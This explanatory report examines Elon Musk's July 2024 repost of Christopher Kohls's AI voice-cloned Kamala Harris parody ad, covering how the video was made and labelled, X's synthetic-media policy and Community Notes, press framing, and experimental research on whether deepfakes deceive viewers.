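# Elon Musk's July 2024 repost of the AI voice-cloned Kamala Harris parody ad

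## What was in the video, and how was it made and labelled?

On 26 July 2024 the American YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the US vice president and the likely Democratic candidate for president. An AI imitation of Harris's voice narrated it, and Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, the owner of the social media platform X, shared the video later that day in his own post, without the title. X counted more than 130 million views of Musk's post. In the argument that followed, people often conflated three questions that need separate answers: whether the video was parody, whether Musk's post deceived anyone, and whether it broke X's rules or any law.

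Harris had been a presidential candidate for less than a week. President Joe Biden withdrew from the race on Sunday 21 July, after a poor debate against Donald Trump in June. Two days later Harris held her first campaign rally, in Milwaukee, where she presented the election as a fight for freedom, according to NY1's *VP Harris campaign unveils first video featuring Beyonce's Freedom* (2024). Her first campaign ad came out on Thursday 25 July. The Hill's *Harris stresses rights, freedom in first campaign video* (2024) describes it as a 79-second video titled "We Choose Freedom", which Harris narrates over a Beyoncé song. Kohls, a conservative commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024),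 from a lawsuit he later brought against California.

Kohls was already making fake political ads. His lawyers, Frank and Schulman (2024), write in *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that he imitates a Democratic politician's advertising but has the politician mock their own candidacy. He lives on the income from his videos on YouTube and X.

### Cloning a voice

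Kohls made the narration by voice cloning, which uses AI trained or conditioned on recordings of a person to turn any text into speech in that person's voice. The user first collects recordings of the target, and for a vice president there are many hours of clear public speech to choose from. A model then captures the pitch, timbre, accent and pacing that make the voice recognisable. Some systems do this by training further on the target's recordings, while others have already learned from many speakers and need only a short sample to imitate a new one. Next the user types a script, and the model generates audio of it in the captured voice, even if the target never spoke those sentences. The user can reword or rerun any line that sounds flat.

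Audio deepfakes had advanced quickly over the previous year, and by the summer of 2024 many commercial and open-source tools could read a text aloud in a specific person's voice, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer*.

"Deepfake" is the wider term for audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The term applies whatever the motive, so a video can be both a deepfake and a parody. Not every fake recording of a politician uses a cloned voice. In *Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist's audio*, the British fact-checker Full Fact traced the sound in another false Harris clip to a human impressionist, and thought AI might have been used to match Harris's lips to it. In Kohls's video, by contrast, the voice is synthetic, but a campaign narrator mostly speaks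 over pictures, so he could replace the narration without matching anyone's lips to it.

Kohls confirmed on X that he had cloned the voice with AI, as The Decoder reported, and told Scripps News that the whole ad took him around 12 hours to make. He would not reveal which software he used. The 12-hour figure is consistent with the timeline in The New York Times' *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies*, which reports that Harris's campaign released the original on Thursday and Kohls had his version online on Friday morning.

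Two specialists in AI-generated media reviewed the audio for the Associated Press and confirmed that AI had generated much of it, according to the agency's report, which KQED published as *Elon Musk Just Shared a Parody Ad* (2024). One of them, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, called the cloned voice "very good". In its *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, the advocacy group Public Citizen described the voice as indistinguishable, or nearly so, from Harris's own.

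For the fact-check *Video Is NOT Real Campaign Ad Using Kamala Harris' Voice, It's Deepfake*, Payne (2024) ran the clip through six audio detectors. Five were on the DeepFake-o-meter, which a media forensics laboratory in Buffalo hosts, and one was from Resemble AI. All six classed the voice as probably or certainly artificial. Kohls's own admission is better evidence, because detectors make mistakes and this soundtrack mixes synthetic speech with real recordings.

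### The video from start to finish

The video runs for just under two minutes, roughly half a minute longer than the ad it imitates. The transcript that Frank and Schulman filed shows the cloned voice alternating with genuine recordings of Harris. Kohls accompanied both with pictures and branding, much of it from the real ad. Readers of short descriptions of a "fake Harris ad" can easily miss this mixture.

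Kohls's video opens with the cloned voice introducing itself as Kamala Harris, "your Democrat candidate for president", and thanking Biden for exposing "his senility at the debate". The wording is slightly out of character, since using "Democrat" as an adjective is a Republican habit and Democrats call themselves "Democratic". The narrator then describes herself as "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that because she is a woman and a person of color, anyone who criticises her must be both sexist and racist. She admits she knows nothing about running the country, but says this is no drawback for a "deep state puppet". (In the language of the American right, the deep state is a hidden bureaucracy that really governs.) She says Biden, her mentor as a puppet, taught her to hide her incompetence. The opening speech ends with mock philosophy about treating insignificant things as significant.

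Here Kohls cuts to a real clip of Harris from March 2022, when she gave a speech about rural broadband in Sunset, Louisiana, and spoke at some length about "the significance of the passage of time". He cuts out part of the middle of the passage, marking the edit with a "swish" sound, so that two of her repetitions are closer together. The video doesn't indicate that she was talking about internet access.

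The cloned voice returns, and the narrator describes what she calls another trick, "trying to sound black". She says she pretends to celebrate Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and does her best Barack Obama impression in speeches. Kohls follows this with a genuine line from a speech Harris had given only days earlier, in which she told her audience that she knew "Donald Trump's type". Harris was drawing on her years as a prosecutor to attack Trump, but the parody uses the line as an example of her delivery.

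Before the third genuine clip, the narrator grants that her work on the causes of the border crisis may have been catastrophic, but boasts that her knowledge of international politics is "truly shocking". The clip is from September 2022, when Harris had just toured the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and spoke of a strong American alliance with the "Republic of North Korea". The American ally is South Korea, and the White House transcript strikes out "North". Kohls trimmed this clip too, with two more audible cuts.

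At the end of the video, the cloned voice garbles a favourite line of Harris's about what can be, "unburdened by what has been", and explains that "what has been" means Joe Biden. The voice suggests, with an expletive bleeped out, that the country has gone to ruin over the past four years, promises worse to come, and cackles.

Each genuine clip directly follows an invented confession, which primes the viewer to hear the clip as proof. Much of the comedy comes from this pairing. The genuine clips also make "fake" an incomplete description of the video, because Harris really did mix up the Koreas. For viewers who missed the joke, real footage of Harris speaking could lend some credibility to the invented sentences around it, whether or not Kohls intended that.

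Kohls also altered the ad's visuals. In the original, *Kamala Harris Launches Her Campaign for President*, Harris (2024) warned of people who want "a country of chaos, of fear, of hate" while the screen showed Trump and his running mate, JD Vance. A photograph of Trump appeared again at the line that no one is above the law. Kohls kept many of the other visuals and the "Harris for President" branding, but The New York Times found that he had removed the images of Trump and Vance and added images of Biden. The change fits the script, in which the imitation Harris disparages herself and Biden.

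### Where the labels stood

Kohls labelled the video a parody in the accompanying text, captioning it "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and giving it the same title on YouTube. He also uploaded it to the video site Rumble, according to Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, a later brief in the same litigation.

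YouTube viewers were given more information than X users were. In his YouTube description, quoted by the fact-checking service VERIFY (2024), Kohls praised Harris's new ad as "clean and professional" and added that "of course" he had to produce a parody. When VERIFY checked a few days after the upload, YouTube was also displaying its notice for altered or synthetic content, which warned that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated". Google, which owns YouTube, requires creators to disclose realistic-looking material of this kind. The notice is therefore weaker evidence of Kohls's candour than the title, since no comparable rule required him to write "PARODY". The notice and the title also gave viewers different information, because a warning about edited sound does not identify a joke and a parody label does not reveal that the voice was machine-generated.

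Public Citizen, which wanted X to take the video down, wrote that the video "does not state that it is a parody or digitally altered media". The Hill also found no disclaimer in the video about the use of AI, and The New York Times found none in the version on X.

These sources are critics and reporters, but the account from Kohls's side fits theirs. Frank and Schulman had good reason to mention a label inside the frame if one existed. Instead, they listed prominent text to help people watching on phones and a Harris logo at the end. They treated a labelled version as something Kohls would have to upload separately, losing some of his reach on platforms like YouTube. They also argued that a disclaimer would not fit on the screen, but they were objecting to the large lettering that a September 2024 California law required, and that objection doesn't apply to a small caption in a corner.

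All the labels were on web pages, not in the video file. Anyone who downloaded the video or put it into a new post therefore passed on the cloned voice, the on-screen text and Harris's branding without a label, and the next viewer could tell it was a joke only from the content. Labelling was weakest on X, where the only disclosure was a single line of text, which Musk left out of his repost.

### What Kohls said he was doing

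In a YouTube video posted on 29 July, Kohls argued that the ad was obviously parody, with or without a label, the Associated Press reported. According to The Decoder, he had already said on X that he believed the satire was so plain that it had not occurred to Musk that anyone could mistake the video for a real campaign ad.

Kohls was cheerful and fairly open about his motives. He told Scripps News that the video was "just a fun video", that he had no sinister intent, and that people who called it deceptive were looking for a way to attack Musk. He was more openly political in the 29 July video, which Payne quotes, saying that he really wanted to "drive the left nuts" and that comedy was the best way to fight the left. These motives are compatible, since political satirists commonly want both to amuse people and to damage their targets. Kohls also had a financial interest in being watched.

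All of these statements date from after the row began, when Kohls had a reputation to defend. But he wrote the title before anyone had complained, and he would hardly have put "PARODY" in it if he had hoped to pass the ad off as genuine. His later labelling was similar. Chavez-Ochoa and colleagues count six mock Harris campaign ads with an AI voice during the 2024 election, all of which Kohls labelled as parody. The only unlabelled video they mention among his political videos of that period is a mock Biden ad that featured the president's gaffes. Together with a script in which a candidate boasts of her own incompetence, this is strong evidence that Kohls made and presented the video as parody.

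It is harder to say whether the video was obviously parody without the label, and Kohls's intentions cannot settle that because it depends on how other people would react. Even the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him, says on its page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he added the label "to avoid all doubt", which at least allows that some viewers might have had doubts. Farid and Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, disagreed about whether most people would believe the voice was Harris's.

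## What did Musk post, how far did it travel, and did it break X's rules?

Musk posted the video on the evening of Friday 26 July with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. He did not mention parody, AI or Kohls. He had endorsed Donald Trump, Harris's opponent, thirteen days earlier, shortly after an assassination attempt on Trump.

Kohls posted the ad at 9:23 am US Eastern time, and Musk reposted it at 7:11 pm, nearly ten hours later. Public Citizen reported these times, and they match the posts' identification numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting. Both numbers appear in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024). The New York Times incorrectly put the gap at eight hours.

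### How the label fell off

Musk placed the video in a new post of his own, without Kohls's parody label. Reposting would have shown Kohls's original post unchanged, and a quote post would have shown it below Musk's comment, so either would have kept the label with the video.

Viewers could click through from Musk's post to Kohls's original, but this helped only people who already had some reason to check. According to Swenson (2024), in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, the Associated Press's first report, people who knew X well might have known to click through, but Musk's caption did not direct them to do so. Two days after Musk's post, an X user wrote in a note that Birdwatch Archive preserves that clicking the video's source in the post led to the original.

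### What 130 million views means

The view count rose very fast and then almost stopped. The New York Times reported 98 million views over the weekend. Engadget's *Elon Musk shared a doctored Harris campaign video on X* gave 119 million by early Sunday afternoon, and Swenson's report gave 123 million. Public Citizen recorded more than 129 million at about noon on Monday 29 July, and the Associated Press's updated story that day, which KQED carried, gave 130 million. The count was just over 135 million in August, according to Mother Jones' *Election Disinformation From Elon Musk Is Drawing Billions of Views on X*, and still 135 million in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's October 2024 study, *Rated Not Helpful*. Roughly 95% of the views therefore came in the first 65 hours.

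The public view count on Musk's post does not show how many people heard the cloned voice or watched to the end. X's *About view counts* defines a view as a logged-in user seeing a post, whether in their feed, in a search or on a profile. Someone who sees it on a computer and then on a phone adds two views. Authors' views of their own posts count, but views of a post embedded on another website do not. X's documentation for developers defines an impression as one appearance of the post on a user's screen, so a person who scrolled past without playing the video probably counted too. X measures video playback separately, including how many users reach each point in a video.

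Musk had more than 193 million followers in early August, according to AFP's *Musk's misleading election posts viewed 1.2 billion times* (2024), about 2,400 times Kohls's 80,000. Kohls's labelled post drew 14.4 million views in the first few days, Quartz reported. That is 180 views per follower, so the video reached far beyond his usual audience, though some of those viewers surely found it through Musk or the news coverage.

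Judging by the two totals, at most about one in nine views of Musk's post led to a click through to Kohls's post, which carried the label. That figure assumes every view of Kohls's post came from Musk's. The true rate must have been lower, because Kohls's followers and other users were also seeing his post.

### Did X's ranking help?

X's default feed ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them, and it includes posts from accounts users do not follow. Changing the ranking can change how far a post travels, so Musk's control of the company made people suspicious, with some reason. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' ranked feeds with chronological ones when X was still called Twitter, and reported that the ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. During the study period, the news site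 Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's posts, which Musk denied.

Graham and Andrejevic, of Queensland University of Technology and Monash University in Australia, looked for a similar effect in the 2024 campaign. They collected views, reposts and likes for Musk and other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October, then used a statistical test to find when Musk's figures departed from their earlier average. The test identified 13 July, the day he endorsed Trump. After that date, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts. The researchers also used a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in a comparison group to remove causes that affect both groups. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports the result as about 6.4 million views for Musk's posts beyond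 the general rise.

The attempt on Trump's life happened on the same day and could also explain the result. The working paper does not mention it, as Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out. Subtracting the comparison group removes a general surge of interest in politics, but not one in Musk in particular, who had just become Trump's most famous backer. Pixel Envy also objects that the paper covers only ten accounts. X had published its ranking code but had not publicly updated it since July 2023, so outsiders could not use it to settle the matter.

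The paper reports averages and does not examine the Harris video. If 6.4 million extra views amount to a 138% rise, Musk's average went from about 4.6 million views a post to about 11 million, and the Harris video drew some twelve times the higher figure. Even if the whole jump came from a change in ranking that multiplied every post's views equally, Musk's post would still have had about 57 million views without that change. A ranking boost may have enlarged the audience, but it is unlikely to be the main reason this post got more views than his others.

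### The rule on synthetic media

The rule in force that July was X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023). Its opening line, which most of the coverage quoted, banned media "that may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". The detailed conditions were narrower, and X would act only if the media was deceptively altered or shared in a deceptive way, and was also likely to cause widespread confusion about public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. Memes and satire were generally exempt unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

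There is a strong case that the video broke the part of X's rules on altered media. X's criteria included overdubbed audio that changes the meaning of a recording and the use of AI to simulate a real person, and Kohls had done both. The only doubt is whether he had altered the video "deceptively". Public Citizen considered the cloned voice deceptive in itself. A defender of the post could answer that a joke impression doesn't deceive anyone who recognizes it as a joke.

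Deceptive alteration was enough to meet the first condition, so X did not also need to find fault with how Musk shared the video, though that is where his post differs most from Kohls's. Musk made no false statement. He gave an opinion and a laughing emoji, and X's policy protected commentary that did not advance a misleading claim. But he left out the one line that told X users the video was a parody. The policy covered context that "could result in confusion" as well as signs of a deliberate intent to deceive, so X could have counted the omission even if it was careless.

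Harm is the weakest part of the case for deleting the post. X's examples of serious harm included mass violence, stalking and voter suppression, and a mock campaign ad doesn't resemble any of them. Public Citizen nevertheless urged X to treat the post as a high-severity violation and remove it. Its fallback request fits the policy better, because X could label media that might cause widespread confusion about social and political matters and limit its spread. Public Citizen argued that such confusion was likely because the most exaggerated lines come later in the video, when fewer people are still watching. That is a fair point about online video in general, but the narrator mentions Biden's "senility" in her first sentence.

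The satire exception and the confusion test both depend on how many viewers thought the voice was Harris's. Musk broke no rule if hardly anyone did, but if many did, the exception didn't apply and X should at least have labelled the post. X published no assessment. The New York Times wrote that the post "would seem to run afoul" of the policy, which is about as much as the evidence supported. Public Citizen's "clearly violates" assumes that many viewers were fooled, which is disputed.

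X applied no label and announced no finding. The post was still unlabelled on Tuesday 30 July, according to Truthout's *Elon Musk Shared Fake Video of Kamala Harris*. X was still using the rule, however. In early August a Mother Jones reporter asked the company about a different doctored video, which seemed to show Harris struggling to finish a sentence and had drawn about 620,000 views. Within about a day, X had labelled it "manipulated media". The cases differ because nobody had presented the second video as a joke, and because Musk owned the company whose staff would have had to rule on his post.

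X has since rewritten the rule. X's *Authenticity* (2025) covers altered media that someone has "shared as authentic", and it allows people to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways". It no longer names an exemption for memes and satire. In its *California Terms of Service Report*, X told the state that it had merged several older policies without removing or changing any of their language, but a comparison of the two texts contradicts this. The new wording would make Musk's post somewhat easier to defend, since he could argue that sharing the video with a laughing emoji was not sharing it as authentic. X's newer penalty for missing AI labels would not apply to the post, because it suspends payments to accounts that share unlabelled AI-generated war footage, as 404 Media reported in *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026).

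### The note that never appeared

X's other means of correction was Community Notes, which relies on volunteers. Contributors need a verified phone number, six months on X and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own only after their ratings have matched the final outcome often enough. Once a note has five ratings, an algorithm decides its status. The algorithm looks for approval from contributors who have disagreed with one another in the past, so a simple majority is not enough. Only contributors can see a note until it earns the status "Helpful".

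Contributors proposed notes on Musk's post within hours. The one in the Birdwatch Archive dates from 3:48 am Eastern time on Saturday, less than nine hours after Musk posted. Its writer linked to Kohls's post and explained that the video was satirical, as the original poster had mentioned, and that it used AI to replicate Harris. Musk's post had left out both facts. Contributors were still rating the note on 5 November, election day, and X never showed it to the public.

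The surviving notes suggest that contributors struggled to agree because some saw no need for a note explaining the joke. The contributor who described the link back to Kohls's post did so in a note on someone else's post about the affair, and insisted that "any viewer could easily see that it's a parody". The system is built to hold back partisan notes, but this disagreement may have led it to hold back a plain description of the video too.

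In August 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, counted 50 posts Musk had made between 1 January and 31 July containing election claims that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. The Harris video was among them, according to Engadget's *Anti-hate group says Elon Musk continues to peddle election falsehoods on X*, although most of the posts alleged that Democrats were importing voters. Together they had nearly 1.2 billion views, about a ninth of them from the Harris post, and none of the posts displayed a Community Note. By November the group had counted 87 posts with 2 billion views, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Musk and X are epicenter of US election misinformation, experts say* (2024).

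For the October study, the group's researchers downloaded more than a million notes from X's public data. They kept those from 1 January to 25 August that contained words such as "ballot" or "vote", then selected posts whose notes had attracted at least 150 ratings. By matching these posts to independent fact-checks, they identified 283 misleading ones. On 209 of these, or 74%, a contributor had proposed an accurate note that the public could not see. Only 20 posts displayed a note, and those posts had 13 times as many views as their notes. The study uses the unpublished correction to Musk's Harris post as an example.

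These figures are good evidence that accurate notes often fail on contested election posts. They don't give a failure rate for X as a whole, since requiring 150 ratings favours contested posts. The group also judged for itself which notes were accurate, and its headline overstates the result by presenting 74% as the share of "accurate Community Notes" when it is the share of posts in the sample. Responding to the general criticism, a spokesperson for X defended Community Notes as an effective way to help people identify misleading content, according to StratNews Global's *X.Com Spreading 'False, Misleading Information' About U.S. Elections*.

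X had also sued the group in 2023, accusing it of unlawfully scraping data from the platform and choosing hateful posts to scare off advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, described the ruling as a finding that X had used the suit to punish criticism. X appealed, and at a hearing in autumn 2026 the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The lawsuit gave the group reason to think badly of X, but anyone can check its October study against the same public data.

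### Musk pins the original

By late Sunday 28 July, Musk had pinned Kohls's post to the top of his profile, KQED reported. Visitors to his profile could now see the word "PARODY" above the video. By pinning the post, Musk also publicly treated the video as a joke, as Kohls had assumed he did. In a reply to California's governor, Musk joked that parody is legal.

But Musk left his first post up with its caption unchanged, and people who saw it in their feeds, in searches or through other users' reposts had no reason to visit his profile, where the correction was. The correction also came late, since the post already had 123 million views when Swenson reported on it on Sunday, about nine-tenths of the views it had by the autumn.

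## How did the Harris campaign and the press respond, and was anyone deceived?

The Harris campaign responded with a single sentence. In an email that VERIFY dates to Sunday 28 July, spokesperson Mia Ehrenberg told the Associated Press that Americans wanted the "real freedom, opportunity and security" Harris was offering, "not the fake, manipulated lies of Elon Musk and Donald Trump". The New York Times and The Hill received essentially the same statement. Freedom was the theme of the ad Kohls had copied, so Ehrenberg was repeating the campaign's message as well as rebutting the video. She also named Trump, although the reports quoting her did not link him to making or sharing it.

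Ehrenberg did not mention AI, the cloned voice or Kohls, and she did not ask X to do anything. None of these outlets reported a separate request from the campaign to remove or label the post, though Public Citizen did demand this. The campaign gave no reasons, but it may have thought that fighting to get the parody deleted would only draw more viewers to it.

Harris later complained about Musk at length, mostly about things other than the repost. *'Musk's millions were deciding factor'* (Sharma, 2025) summarises her memoir, *107 Days*, in which she recalls taking a Silicon Valley donor aside on 11 August 2024, about two weeks after the repost. She told the donor she was worried about Musk and wanted to know that friendly people in the industry were putting money into fighting misinformation. In the passages Sharma quotes, the only fake she singles out is an AI picture of her in a cap with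 a hammer and sickle. Her main complaint is that Musk spent at least $288 million supporting Trump.

### Klobuchar's warning and Kohls's answer

Other Democrats criticized the platform. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota wrote on Sunday that if X did not label the video as altered AI content, it would be breaking its own rules and "unleashing an entire election season of fake AI voice and image-altered content". She said this would happen "regardless of party". Scripps News' *Man behind viral AI-generated Kamala Harris video* quotes her post and notes that she had introduced a bill in March to ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates and require disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. The Hill reported that Representative Barbara Lee of California called the video "disgusting" on Monday and said social media needed guardrails. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wanted a law against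 such videos.

Kohls thought such critics' real target was Musk, and told Scripps News that "leftists need to relax". He had a point about motive, since the elected officials who complained were Democrats and Musk had just endorsed their opponent. But partisan critics can still be right about a rule, and his answer did not address Klobuchar's request for a label. When Scripps News asked X for comment, the company sent an automatic reply that said "Busy now, please check back later."

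### "Deepfake", "manipulated" or "parody"

The New York Times framed the story as one about deepfakes from its first sentence, calling them one of the thorniest issues in US politics. It said that someone appeared to have altered the voice-over "in a deceptive manner" and that Musk's post seemed to break X's policy. It also reported that Kohls had called the video a parody and that neither he nor Musk had answered its questions. After the article appeared, Kohls insisted on X that he had marked the post clearly, according to The Decoder.

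The Associated Press changed its wording as it learned more. Its first report, on Sunday 28 July, opened by describing "a manipulated video" that mimicked Harris's voice. Neither Musk nor Kohls had yet replied to the agency. By the next day Musk had pinned Kohls's labelled post, and Kohls had pointed a reporter to his defence of the video on YouTube. ABC News published the agency's later version as *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. "Parody ad" had replaced "manipulated video" in the headline, though the web address still contains the old phrase, and the opening sentence now described a video made with a voice-cloning tool.

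The Associated Press changed its story less than the new headline suggests. It had reported Kohls's parody label from the start, and the later version still called the video a "fake ad" and quoted experts who were worried about it. But the later version dropped a remark by Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, that he did not think the video was "obviously a joke", a point on which Kohls had by then gone on record.

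All three words were accurate, but they drew attention to different issues. "Manipulated" is the word X's policy uses, so it raised the question of whether Musk had broken his own rules. "Parody" describes what Kohls was trying to do, and it makes complaints about the video sound humourless.

Calling the video a "deepfake" grouped it with frauds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* discussed it alongside the robocalls of January 2024, in which a cloned Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from their primary. The technology is similar, but the robocalls gave voters a false instruction and contained no joke that could alert them to the fake.

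Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* (2024) combined the terms "deepfake" and "parody" in its title. Axios accepted that Americans have long mocked politicians with doctored media, from the JibJab cartoons of 2004 to the comedian Sarah Cooper's lip-syncing of Trump in 2020. But it worried that AI makes such work realistic enough for "it's just a parody" to become an excuse for anything. On 30 July, Axios still thought it was unclear whether AI had produced the voice, although Kohls had said on YouTube the day before that it had.

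### Did viewers believe it?

Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, and Weissman gave the Associated Press opposite predictions. Farid expected that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but he thought the video could still affect them because it was "that much more powerful when the words are in her voice". Weissman said, "I'm certain that most people looking at it don't assume it's a joke." He reasoned that viewers would find the script believable if they had already heard Harris's opponents say the same things about her.

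Weissman's confidence is hard to justify. He told the Associated Press that the quality "isn't great" but was good enough, yet in his letter to X on Monday he described a high-quality voice that listeners could hardly tell from the real one. In Public Citizen's *X Must Take Down Harris Deepfake To Comply With Its Own Policies*, he changed his claim about "most people" to one about "many viewers", and cited the video as proof that commentators were wrong to think the fear of political deepfakes exaggerated. His organisation was campaigning for laws on political deepfakes. None of this makes him wrong, but he offered no evidence about actual viewers.

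Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, took nearly the opposite position in Indicator. He did not think anyone had believed that Harris called Biden a deep state puppet, or at least not "anyone who would be affected by a warning label". He called the clip "more meme than misinformation" and compared it with AI material from elections in India and South Africa, which was used mainly to entertain committed partisans.

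Mantzarlis complained that YouTube had promised in March to put a prominent label on AI videos about sensitive topics such as elections, and had shown a mock-up with the label over the picture. But on Kohls's video, viewers had to click "more" in the description to find the notice.

Other writers who disliked what Musk had done also doubted that the video fooled many people. Gizmodo wrote in *Elon Musk Posts AI-Generated Propaganda in Push to Get Trump Elected* that it was "unlikely many people" took it for real. Platformer called the parody "fairly self-evident" in *Welcome to the shitpost election*. (A shitpost is a deliberately crude or absurd post meant to derail a discussion.) Platformer compared the video with the invented story, then popular among Democrats, that JD Vance had written about having sex with a couch. It argued that people shared both as jokes but would not have minded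 if somebody believed them. These judgments deserve some weight because the writers had no wish to excuse Musk, but journalists who cover technology and politics are also more likely than most people to recognize a parody.

Truthout quoted two experts on how less attentive viewers might take the clip. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that one audience may miss a parody that another quickly recognises, especially if it fits what they already think of the candidate. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded the deepfake-detection nonprofit TrueMedia.org, argued that with so many views, some people were bound to take the clip as informative, if not genuine.

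The video could have deceived only a small share of its viewers and still have deceived many people. If, hypothetically, 10 million people played it and one in a hundred believed it, that would be 100,000 people.

The only direct evidence from viewers is anecdotal. VERIFY noticed, but did not count, comments from people asking whether the video was real or made with AI. These comments are some evidence that the joke was not obvious to everyone. But the people who asked were already suspicious, and viewers who were completely fooled would have had no reason to ask.

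No survey seems to have measured whether people believed this video. *Generative artificial intelligence, misinformation and political polarization* (Kelani and Lepadatu, 2026) examined deepfakes of the 2024 election on X and users' comments, but it studied how people framed and discussed the deepfakes and did not try to measure their influence.

### Evidence from experiments

Experiments on other fakes suggest that some viewers would not have recognized the voice in the video as fake by its sound. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs and played clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical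 listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for real clips of two different people with similar voices. The remaining listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They identified the clones correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Farid therefore cannot have based his forecast about the Harris video only on people's ability to hear that a voice is fake. The study's listeners also had a harder task than Musk's viewers. They did better with longer clips, but the clips averaged only about five seconds, and Kohls's video runs for nearly two minutes. The speakers were also strangers to them, whereas the video imitates a famous politician. More importantly, the cloned voices repeated ordinary sentences that the volunteers had really spoken, so listeners could not use the words to identify a fake.

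The words in Kohls's video are the best clue that it is fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested the effect of content with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In one of their two experiments, people scrolled through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Only 21% correctly identified a clip in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one in which Trump announced his resignation, according to an article from Lucas's university, WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Kohls's video, in which the candidate calls herself a puppet and a diversity hire, is much closer to the second clip. That favours Farid and Mantzarlis over Weissman, though the researchers had told people to look for fakes.

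In the other experiment they had not. Participants saw a Facebook-style feed that included a scandal the researchers had invented about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio or text did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The video also did not hurt her significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.

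These results are evidence against the idea that fake footage is especially persuasive, and they give little support to Farid's belief that words are more convincing in the target's own voice. They do not show that deepfakes are harmless, since about two in five people believed the scandal in each format. The 42% figure cannot be applied to Kohls's video, because Barari and colleagues presented the scandal as news, without jokes to signal that it was fake, and made their deepfakes with 2020 technology.

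They also found that people often dismissed genuine footage that embarrassed their own party, a mistake that may matter more here. Half of the Republicans accepted a real clip of Barack Obama caught on an open microphone with the Russian president, but only 20% of the Democrats did. Harris's supporters could have made the same mistake with Kohls's video by assuming that he had also faked the genuine clips, such as her slip about North Korea.

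Farid's other suggestion, that a fake can hurt its target without convincing the audience, has better support. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Participants found the implausible deepfakes much less credible, but these did more harm to the politician's standing.

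In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues report a larger experiment, in which they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the same two countries three times over nearly a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a fake in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants.

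*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers rated deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma far less believable than the real speeches, but thought less of the two politicians anyway. Fact-checks made viewers believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the last survey.

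Kohls's video probably would not work in the same way. The Pelosi and Buma fakes hurt them most among their own supporters, who seemed to see a politician they liked abandoning their shared beliefs. A Harris supporter who heard "Harris" call herself incompetent would more likely have recognised an opponent's insult. People who already disliked the two politicians hardly changed their ratings, because there was little room to go lower, and many people who enjoyed Kohls's ad presumably already disliked Harris. Hameleers and his colleagues also used voice actors and made serious speeches, not comedy. Based on their results, the ad could have slightly and briefly lowered Harris's standing, mainly among viewers without firm views of her.

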